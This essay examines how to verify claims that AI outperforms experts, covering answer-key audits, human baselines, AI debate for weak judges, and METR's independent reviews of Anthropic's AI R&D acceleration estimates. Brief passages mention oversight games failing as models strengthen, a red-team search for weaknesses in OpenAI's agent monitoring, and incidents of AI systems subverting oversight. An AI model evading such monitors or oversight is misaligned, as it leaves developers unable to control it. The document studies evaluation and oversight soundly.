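*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compares two panels that rated the same 1,600 summaries in the SummEval collection, which came from 16 systems that each summarised 100 news articles. One panel had three experts and the other had five crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks). Both scored the summaries for qualities such as coherence. A model judge's scores correlated 0.55 with the experts' average and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. An evaluator with only one of these panels could therefore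 conclude that the judge works or that it is useless, depending on which panel it was.

The crowdworkers agreed with one another more than they would have by guessing. One crowdworker's scores correlated 0.62 with the average of the other four, compared with 0.76 for the experts. But the crowdworkers did not agree about which systems were better. The system that wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' average scores, depending on which quality they rated, and about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers', which is no more than chance. The crowdworkers' scores depended partly on which article was summarized.

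Evaluators can run the same check on a panel that rates plans. If the scores depend on how difficult the week was and hardly at all on who made the timetable, they can't show who plans better, even if the panel's members agree closely.

The way evaluators collect verdicts also affects agreement. The SummEval experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's first-round scores during the second. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the first round, they had agreed slightly less than the crowdworkers, whose agreement was 0.49. Conferring can correct oversights, but it can also make people conform, so evaluators should record independent scores first.

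Narayanan's result shows that the two panels measured different things. It doesn't show that the experts were right, because no later outcome can test their judgement of a summary. Later work did test the judgement of HAWK's reviewers, who had found no fatal weakness in two years, when a researcher and a model found one in 60 hours. This single case can't show how often expert reviewers are wrong.

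A hospital could measure this for its own schedulers by showing them 200 old timetables, half from weeks that ran well and half from weeks that didn't, without saying which were which. If they approved 90 of the good timetables and 40 of the bad ones, their approval would multiply the odds that a timetable is good by 2.25, even if they all agreed on every one. But the hospital would only have records for timetables it had chosen to use, so the test would reveal little about how well schedulers judge the unusual ones a model might propose.

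### Errors in expert-written answer keys

Answer keys provide more evidence about expert error, because other people can work through the questions again. The best-studied example is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions written by nearly 1,000 specialists.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the organisers' own audits, for which they recruited students from leading US universities to solve samples of the questions in full. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes a check in which the research group FutureHouse combined an AI literature-search tool with outside experts. Zhai, Wang and colleagues had experts and several AI models go through the whole set for *HLE-Verified* (2026), a project of the Chinese AI developer Alibaba. Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists examine the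 physics questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026).

| Audit of HLE | Questions checked | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers, all subjects | A sample of 200 | Experts disputed 15.4% of the answers |
| Organisers, biology, chemistry and health | A subset | Experts disputed about 18%, or 25% if one dissenter is enough |
| FutureHouse, chemistry and biology | 321 | Published research contradicted about 30% |
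| Zhai and colleagues, all subjects | 2,500 | 668 correct as written, 1,143 revised, 689 unsettled |
| Ansari and colleagues, physics | 98 out of 202 | 86 faulty questions or answers, 4 grading mistakes, 8 errors by the model |

These figures measure different things. Zhai and colleagues' 1,143 revisions include questions where only the worked explanation was wrong, which doesn't affect scores. The rise from 18% to 25% shows that the number of reviewers matters too. Sometimes one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others had doubted.

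The organisers' selection method probably increased the share of questions with wrong answers in the key. They kept only questions that leading models got wrong, and they did not expect reviewers to check every solution in full. Suppose specialists write 1,000 questions, 30 of them with wrong answers in the key, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 970. The filter removes 776 sound questions and keeps 194. It also keeps nearly all 30 faulty ones, because a model that answers those correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 3% to about 13%.

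Errors in the answer key also limit what a high score can mean. If 15% of the answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 85%, and a model that scores 95% must be matching some of the key's mistakes.

Correcting an answer key can introduce a new bias. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit, but the auditors looked for faults only among questions that Sol had failed, and removed the faulty ones. Sol's score was equivalent to about 96 correct answers out of 202 before the audit and about 91 out of 116 afterwards. The percentage rose because the audit removed 86 questions that Sol was failing and kept any faulty questions it had passed. Debugging test software only when a model fails introduces the same bias.

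The correction probably still moved scores in the right direction. Claude Fable 5's score rose from 47.0% to 75.7% on the same questions, although its failures weren't used to choose which ones to audit. On CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter physics, the physicists checked all 50 questions, whether or not the model had passed them. They repaired 29 and dropped one, and Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Many of the repairs to the physics tests supplied a missing assumption. For example, a question in another test, CritPt, didn't say which of two standard conventions to use, and the two gave energies that differed by a factor of four.

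Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, which typically take a specialist several hours each. In May 2026, Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After people checked the problems, the June release corrected 135 and removed 12, together 42% of the set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Some of these errors had probably lowered models' scores. In an earlier test, reported in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro had solved two problems that were scored as failures because the original versions were faulty.

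### What a human score means

A claim that a model beats experts also requires a score for the experts, which evaluators often measure carelessly. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, drew up a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines and used it to review 115 baselines. They concluded that current methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and models reliably. *HumanVQA* (2026) found that 49 of 101 reports on tests of image understanding gave a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit for the human participants. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found similar gaps in language research from 2023 to 2025, even though researchers increasingly use human ratings to validate model judges.

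*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report any differences between the test people took and the one the model took. It asks developers without a human baseline to explain why and offer another reference point, such as the scores of earlier models.

Even a well-documented baseline can mislead if it is reduced to one number. The public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, lists a human score of 100%. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, points out that no individual is known to have scored 100%. The figure means that at least two of the people who tried each puzzle, usually nine or ten, solved it or part of it. The organisers included only puzzles that met this condition, so the panel's score had to be 100%.

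An average of about 4.8 people solved each puzzle used to rank AI systems, so the average participant scored 53% or lower. If nine people each have an even chance of solving a puzzle, at least two will solve it 98% of the time. An average of around 50% is therefore compatible with a panel score near 100%. The panel score shows that people can solve the puzzles, while the average shows how a typical participant did. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 85%, far above the average participant but below the "human" score on the leaderboard.

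The average may also understate what people can do. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, so they could earn more by skipping the hard ones.

### Tasks too long to time

METR's time horizons depend on how long tasks take people. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a set of about 230 tasks, for which METR either timed people or estimated how long they would need. The METR page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Collecting longer tasks takes a lot of human labor. Timing five people on each of twenty 40-hour tasks would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work, and some of those people would fail or give up.

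Human testers' motivation also matters. Another forum post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, compared Claude Opus 4.5 with the success rates of METR's own human testers, who by METR's account did not have strong incentives to succeed. It calculated that people start to do better than the model on tasks that take 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. That figure falls to 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks. The post presents the larger figure as a reason to collect better baselines, not as a literal estimate.

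Some researchers propose estimating how long people take on tasks without timing anyone. *BRIDGE* (2026) predicts this time from how well models perform, and also tests the simpler method of asking Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 for an estimate. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.42 between a fitted difficulty score and the time people took on 1,676 tasks.

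These estimates can help evaluators decide which tasks are worth timing, but they are poor evidence that a model matches people on long tasks. If evaluators call a task "40 hours long" because most models fail it, a model that passes has outperformed other models but has not been compared with a person. Researchers can check the estimates against real working times for short tasks, but they have few such times for tasks longer than 16 hours.

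### Judging work beyond the reviewer's ability

A reviewer can often check work that they couldn't have produced. The physicists who audited CritPt derived their own solutions and found that GPT-5.6 Sol was usually right, although its published score suggested that it was usually wrong. Mathematicians also checked AI systems' answers in the second round of First Proof, a test of ten hard problems. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, two or three referees reviewed each question and graded the answers on a four-step scale from essentially flawless to rejected.

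This kind of refereeing may not keep up with demand. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports a fear that subtly wrong AI proofs will soon outnumber the people available to check them. A research plan can also be too complex for any referee to check fully.

Researchers have therefore tried giving reviewers AI help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the models also reported flaws that didn't exist. Another method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them.

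In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate in experiments with a total of 507 non-experts. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

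| Help given to human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate between two AI systems | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate improved the judges' accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but they were still not very accurate, since guessing would have been right half the time. If a verdict is right 57.6% of the time, whichever answer is true, it multiplies the odds on the chosen answer by only about 1.4. The weighted vote multiplies them by 1.9. On a related question that the debate hadn't covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily have been chance.

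AI judges started out knowing much more about the same topics. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not quite statistically significant). Debate helped the people in Carro and colleagues' study, but they remained less accurate than the models that were supposed to be the weaker judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar gap on claims about COVID-19. Human judges who read debates reached 70.1% accuracy, while AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

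These participants were lay people, and experts reviewing a plan would start with more knowledge. But an expert reviewing a plan beyond anyone's ability is in a similar position to a lay person reading about mirror life.

### Does AI help bring the circularity back?

There is a good case that AI assistance weakens a reviewer's verdict as ground truth, because the verdict was supposed to be independent of the model and now depends partly on a model's output. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers, whether or not the advisers were right, so the judges' accuracy fell as the advisers improved. Debate may fail to prevent this, although it is meant to by giving each side an opponent, because two copies of one model may share a mistake that neither will point out. Carro and colleagues always assigned one debater the true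 statement, so the right answer was available to the judge, but both sides may be wrong in a debate over a plan.

The counterargument is that help from a model is no more circular than help from a witness with a stake in the outcome, as long as the reviewer checks its claims. If a critic reports that the timetable double-books an anaesthetist on Tuesday, the scheduler can check Tuesday's timetable. The critic's reliability then affects only how quickly the scheduler finds the error. In the FrontierMath review, for example, models flagged problems and people confirmed the errors before Epoch AI changed the scores. Evaluators can also test this help on questions with known answers, as Carro and colleagues did.

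Each argument is right about a different part of a review. A flaw that the reviewer has confirmed is independent evidence, whoever found it first, but a report of no flaws is only as reliable as the critic's ability to find them. As with self-assessment, criticism is therefore stronger evidence than approval, but a claim that a model plans better than experts depends on approvals.

Testing AI help on known cases supports reviewers' approvals of new plans only while those plans resemble the test cases. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also describes a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate, in which overseers succeeded less often as the overseen system got stronger. Evaluators should therefore repeat the test for each new model. They should also report separately how reviewers do on flaws the AI critic misses, since people who trust a clean report may stop looking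 for problems they would have found alone.

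## How independent must the reviewers be?

A reviewer who can spot a flaw may have a reason to overlook it or may not be allowed to report it. This matters little for a proof, because anyone can rerun the proof checker. But it matters a great deal when the claim is that AI is speeding up AI development, since most of the evidence is inside AI companies and the people who know it best work there and use the company's models every day. Developers assess this claim because much faster AI research could produce dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared for them.

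### Sixteen employees

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could automate enough AI research to need a stricter safety standard. Its benchmarks could no longer rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic wrote in its risk report that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. An in-house team criticised the findings, and the chief executive and the officer in charge of safety policy made the decision.

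METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research and development (R&D) was very low. One problem was that the lowest answer in a survey of employees was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low.

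The result was not unanimous at first either. Five of the 16 gave some other answer, and Anthropic contacted them for clarification. It reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted this as a "no". An accurate count would therefore be 15 people who thought the model had less than an even chance of meeting the threshold, and one missing answer.

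The summaries METR received gave it no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five respondents hard, and it rated the follow-up a minor issue. But nobody asked whether the other 11 had also misread the question, so the follow-up was one-sided, like debugging test software only when a model fails.

METR also thought the survey's wording might have encouraged low estimates. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the stricter safety level in or out, and the table containing the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

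METR considered two gaps in Anthropic's reasoning more serious. Anthropic assumed without argument that AI research is an early indicator for other kinds of research, such as work on weapons. It also treated the lack of full automation as enough to call the risk low. But research could still accelerate enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only set the direction.

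METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report. The months of public use are good evidence about Opus 4.6, but they came too late to help Anthropic decide whether to release it. There is also no such evidence for a model that a company uses only internally.

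In response to METR's draft, Anthropic planned to disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR published a second version of its review, in which it assumed both corrections but kept its main objections.

### Feeling faster

METR's doubts about the survey came partly from its own experiments. In early 2025 it ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers believed that AI had made them faster, and on average they overestimated the time it saved them by about 40 percentage points.

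Those developers used tools from early 2025, so the trial is weak evidence of how much AI helps now. But it shows that experienced people can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

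METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. Suppose ten tasks would each take an hour without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. A developer who holds back those three will show a saving of 5%, although the average saving across all ten is 27.5%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

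As developers become less willing to work without AI, randomised trials become harder to run and researchers rely more on surveys. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and value, which earlier surveys had tended to mix. Speed is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value is how much more useful the person's work has become. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week gains a lot of speed, but little value if the project hardly needed a dashboard. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, while the medians for three differently worded questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

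Even the answers about value may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. That knowledge may have made them more accurate or too sceptical. The sample was not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

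METR advises AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to prioritize surveying managers or productivity researchers over the people doing the work. That would make the answers more useful, but a manager at the company still has a stake in them.

### From faster staff to faster progress

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, and reports that it has not. Earlier, it asked only whether a model could replace a junior researcher. The new question is better because it covers partial automation, but it is harder to answer because somebody has to measure the pace of progress and then work out how much of the change was due to AI.

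Staff impressions are a poor guide to that pace. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). They voted with emoji reactions, which colleagues can normally see, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

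Even if the figure were right, Anthropic would not be improving its models 12 times faster. Suppose half the time needed to produce a better model is staff work and half is waiting for training runs. If the staff work went 12 times faster, the whole process would speed up by a factor of only 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.85. With infinitely fast staff, the factor would be 2. The real limit could be higher, because staff can use the time they save to choose better experiments.

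METR measured the pace of progress more directly in an assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3, and Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous.

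The main calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. It rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

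When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have scored below their true ability, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Anthropic had also gone through a fairly slow period before late 2025, so its later progress may look faster by comparison.

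The cause of the acceleration was even harder to find. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed. One researcher told METR that people now try many ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

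METR's estimate is compatible with Anthropic's statement that AI has not doubled the pace. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it by a factor of 1.8. If the pace has instead risen by a factor of 2.25, which is well within METR's range of uncertainty, the same 80% share means AI alone has doubled it. So the evidence isn't enough to determine whether Anthropic has passed its own test.

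Anthropic's public and private statements show what an outside reviewer can add in such a case. The public version of its August 2026 risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but also called a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

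In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Money

A reviewer can be independent in some ways but not others. METR's financial independence is strong. METR relies mainly on donations, has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to METR's *Updates*. It does accept large amounts of free model use from developers, but an organisation with that much money could probably manage if a developer withdrew it.

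METR depends on developers more for access than for money. Of the 15 model evaluation reports METR lists, it produced 12 in partnership with a developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. Testing a released model from outside can show what the model does, but not how much it speeds up work inside the company that built it. METR can assess that only if the company invites it, and a reviewer who wants another invitation has a reason to be gentle. METR's published criticisms of Anthropic suggest it has mostly resisted that incentive, and Anthropic has kept inviting it back.

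Employees have more obvious conflicts of interest, which could bias them in either direction. A finding that a model had crossed the threshold could require the company to adopt more expensive safeguards. But a finding that AI was rapidly speeding up research might please investors. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time of METR's assessment.

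### Access, questions and the right to publish

The terms of METR's work at Anthropic changed during 2026.

| | Review published in May | Assessment published in November |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Non-public documents, the survey questions and summaries of the follow-ups | Scores of unreleased models, internal training data and about 15 interviews |
| Choice of questions | The claims in Anthropic's risk report | METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline requests for information |
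| Right to publish | Anthropic could redact the review or veto it, and did neither | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

Brinsa reports that METR's access in the autumn was better than METR had expected, although its staff neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. They learned when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees, including models the company never released. An outsider who knows only the public release dates can't tell how long the company has already been using a model to help build its successor.

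Anthropic went further on 15 October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and a workspace. It also relays a comment by Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. She is right, because two reviewers with the same access but different methods could reach different answers.

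Reviewers who only examine a developer's report can miss whatever the report leaves out. The May review had this weakness, although METR partly overcame it by pointing out that research could accelerate without full automation. In the autumn METR chose its own methods, but it still had to work largely from records that Anthropic had decided to keep. A developer that has never recorded how researchers spent their time can't supply that information later.

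Who can order a review also matters. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so when Mowshowitz (2026) discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. If a company's managers choose which documents outsiders review, they can leave out the ones they are least sure of.

On paper, the reviewers' right to publish improved most. Anthropic gave up its general veto over METR's findings and kept only the right to redact, and the Japanese journalist Akinai (2026) reports that it also can't veto publication of the embedded team's risk analysis. But Anthropic hadn't used its veto in the spring, and in the autumn it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).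 METR could publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered, but readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted by Brinsa).

Others must be able to check a verified measurement, and they mostly can't check METR's estimate. OpenAI's 2026 playbook for outside evaluators recommends that reports describe the conditions behind a score, but evaluators can't describe them fully if the developer treats them as secret. Some reviews involve less secrecy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, apart from cases noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. That report was about AI agents escaping their developers' control, a subject that probably reveals less about how to train a better model.

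Reviewers also need employees who feel free to talk to them. The Associated Press reported that on 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced the dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

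The public evidence doesn't show whose account is right. But the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with outside reviewers even if OpenAI's account is correct, because staff can't easily tell which conversations the company will punish. OpenAI did not cut METR off altogether. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. They found several new ones.

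A company that wants candid interviews could let the reviewers choose whom to speak to, keep the names from managers and agree in writing which subjects staff may discuss.

### Help from the evaluated model

An outside reviewer can take no money or instructions from the developer and still rely on its model. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic supplied free tokens for the October assessment and that METR used them mostly for data analysis, so Anthropic's models probably helped to analyse how much they themselves help. METR had similarly used Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate participants' salaries in its survey of technical workers.

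The October assessment may not qualify as independent review under a strict definition, which rules out using the evaluated model to reach a verdict. How much this matters depends on what the model did. If it wrote code to fit a line through benchmark scores, a mistake is likely to show up when a person reads the code or another developer's model writes a second version. If it summarised interviews and left out a remark that AI had slowed someone down, nobody would notice without going back to the interviews. Reviewers should therefore say which parts of the work the model did, and people should do the parts that call for judgement.

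### The case for internal judgement

Developers have good reasons to rely on their own staff. A benchmark is little use once models reach its maximum score, and people who use a model on long research projects see failures that no benchmark covers. Anthropic gave METR examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 had made, and METR counted them, along with other internal information, as meaningful evidence that the risk was lower. Outsiders with a few weeks of access could easily have missed such mistakes.

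Staff can describe such failures much better than they can estimate a speedup multiplier. Outsiders can check whether the model repeats a reported mistake, but they can't check an employee's feeling of working 12 times faster, because it depends on a guess about how the same month would have gone without AI.

Anthropic also tried to rely less on the survey. It had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, as the stricter standard would require, so that compliance would not rest on such a subjective judgement. This is a sensible response to weak evidence, because when the precautions a threshold calls for are practical, a company can take them before anyone has established that the model crossed it.

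The argument for secrecy is harder to assess. Anthropic says some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and that its redactions of the October assessment removed details that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

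Publishing a recipe for faster AI research could add to the risk the assessment was meant to measure. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, so outsiders can't tell from the stated reason whether each one was necessary. The agreement between McCandlish and METR is also weaker support than it looks, because both relied on Anthropic's records and would share any error in them.

A second outside team could help without making anything public. It would work from the same confidential evidence and reach its own estimate before seeing METR's. If the two estimates agreed, readers would have less reason to fear that METR's choice of method had determined its answer. But neither team could detect a fault in Anthropic's records without checking some of them against their original sources.

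Companies could also publish figures that reveal less. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers divide their time, what share of research spending goes to capital, and incidents in which AI systems subvert their instructions or oversight. None of these alone would measure the acceleration. But if companies and reviewers agreed on the definitions in advance and published the figures regularly, a company would find it harder to choose whichever measure looked best that year.

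### The auditors due by 31 December

In September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says they pledged in it to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before those standards exist.

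Anthropic has said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. It is working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Companies normally pay the auditors they hire, but Anthropic does not pay METR. A firm that earns much of its income from one developer has an obvious reason to keep that developer happy, though it can still audit honestly. That incentive would be weaker if all the developers paid into a common fund and somebody else chose the auditor.

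An "auditor" could do anything from checking that a company followed its own procedures to measuring how much AI is speeding up the company's research. A company could pass the first kind of audit with a survey like the one for Opus 4.6, as long as its procedures called for a survey and it counted the answers correctly. To judge the speedup, auditors would need at least the access METR had in the autumn of 2026, and the right to say publicly when the evidence doesn't support the company's conclusion.

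## What would show that an AI plans better than people?

Even auditors with full access to a company's records would have to decide what makes one plan better than another. They could have a program check the plans against written rules, ask experts to judge them, or have somebody carry them out and measure the results. An AI system can beat people on one of these checks and lose on another, so anyone who claims that an AI plans better than people needs to say which check they used.

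| Check | Example from hospital scheduling | What a win shows |
|---|---|---|
| A program tests the plan | No surgeon is in two theatres at once | The plan obeys the rules that somebody wrote down |
| Experts compare plans | Experienced schedulers prefer one timetable to another | Experts expect the plan to work better |
| Somebody carries out the plan | The hospital cancels fewer operations | The plan worked better under that week's conditions |

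### Plans that a program can check

In formal planning, people describe a problem in a language that a computer can process, listing the starting situation, the possible actions, what each action changes, and the goal. For example, a truck starts in Paris, can drive between connected cities, and has to deliver a package to London. A plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and a program can check every step.

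Machines could beat ordinary people at such problems before language models could. A common test is Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), 50 people tried one Blocksworld problem each, and 39 (78%) produced a valid plan. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, ran a conventional planning program called Fast Downward on 600 problems with three to five blocks. It solved them all, which no person could improve on, and took about a quarter of a second for each. The comparison is inexact because the people weren't expert planners and the two sets of problems weren't identical.

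Language models have recently caught up with conventional planners on some harder problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested both on 360 new problems of eight types, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, while the best of three conventional planners solved 234.

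That lead depends on the mix of problems. Gemini beat all three planners on four of the eight types and lost to at least one of them on the other four. On one type, Rovers, it solved 16 of 45 problems, while the best planner solved 34. Running all three planners on every problem would have solved at least 253, the total from using the best planner for each type. Conventional planners also need far less computing power, and Corrêa and colleagues note that these planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest possible plan.

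None of these results shows that a language model plans better than a human expert, because an expert with a formal planning problem would use conventional planning software. The model should be compared with a person using that software. A hospital's weekly schedule is also hard to describe completely in formal rules, which would have to cover details like which surgeons refuse to share an operating theatre.

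### Plans that experts judge

In the autumn of 2025, the US Air Force compared AI tools with professional planners. It gave simulated battle problems, including planning an airstrike and protecting a disabled Navy vessel, to military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain and to AI tools from six companies. Both groups had to propose courses of action, which are outline plans for achieving a commander's goal. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people typically took about 19 minutes, and that 48% of their proposals were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools could produce proposals in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's proposals were viable and valid.

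The experiment's conditions favoured the AI tools. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, says the organisers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and the people often forgot or misremembered details under pressure. The company whose tool performed best had reorganised all the data so its software could use it.

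The 97% is also the result for the best of six tools, so luck may have raised it a little. The Air Force evaluated the proposals, but neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how many there were, who judged them or whether the judges knew which ones came from machines. Nobody carried out the plans, and proposing a course of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. The result is good evidence that a well-prepared tool can write more acceptable outlines than stressed operators facing unfamiliar problems. It is weak evidence of how such a tool would compare with planners who specialise in those problems and have time to think.

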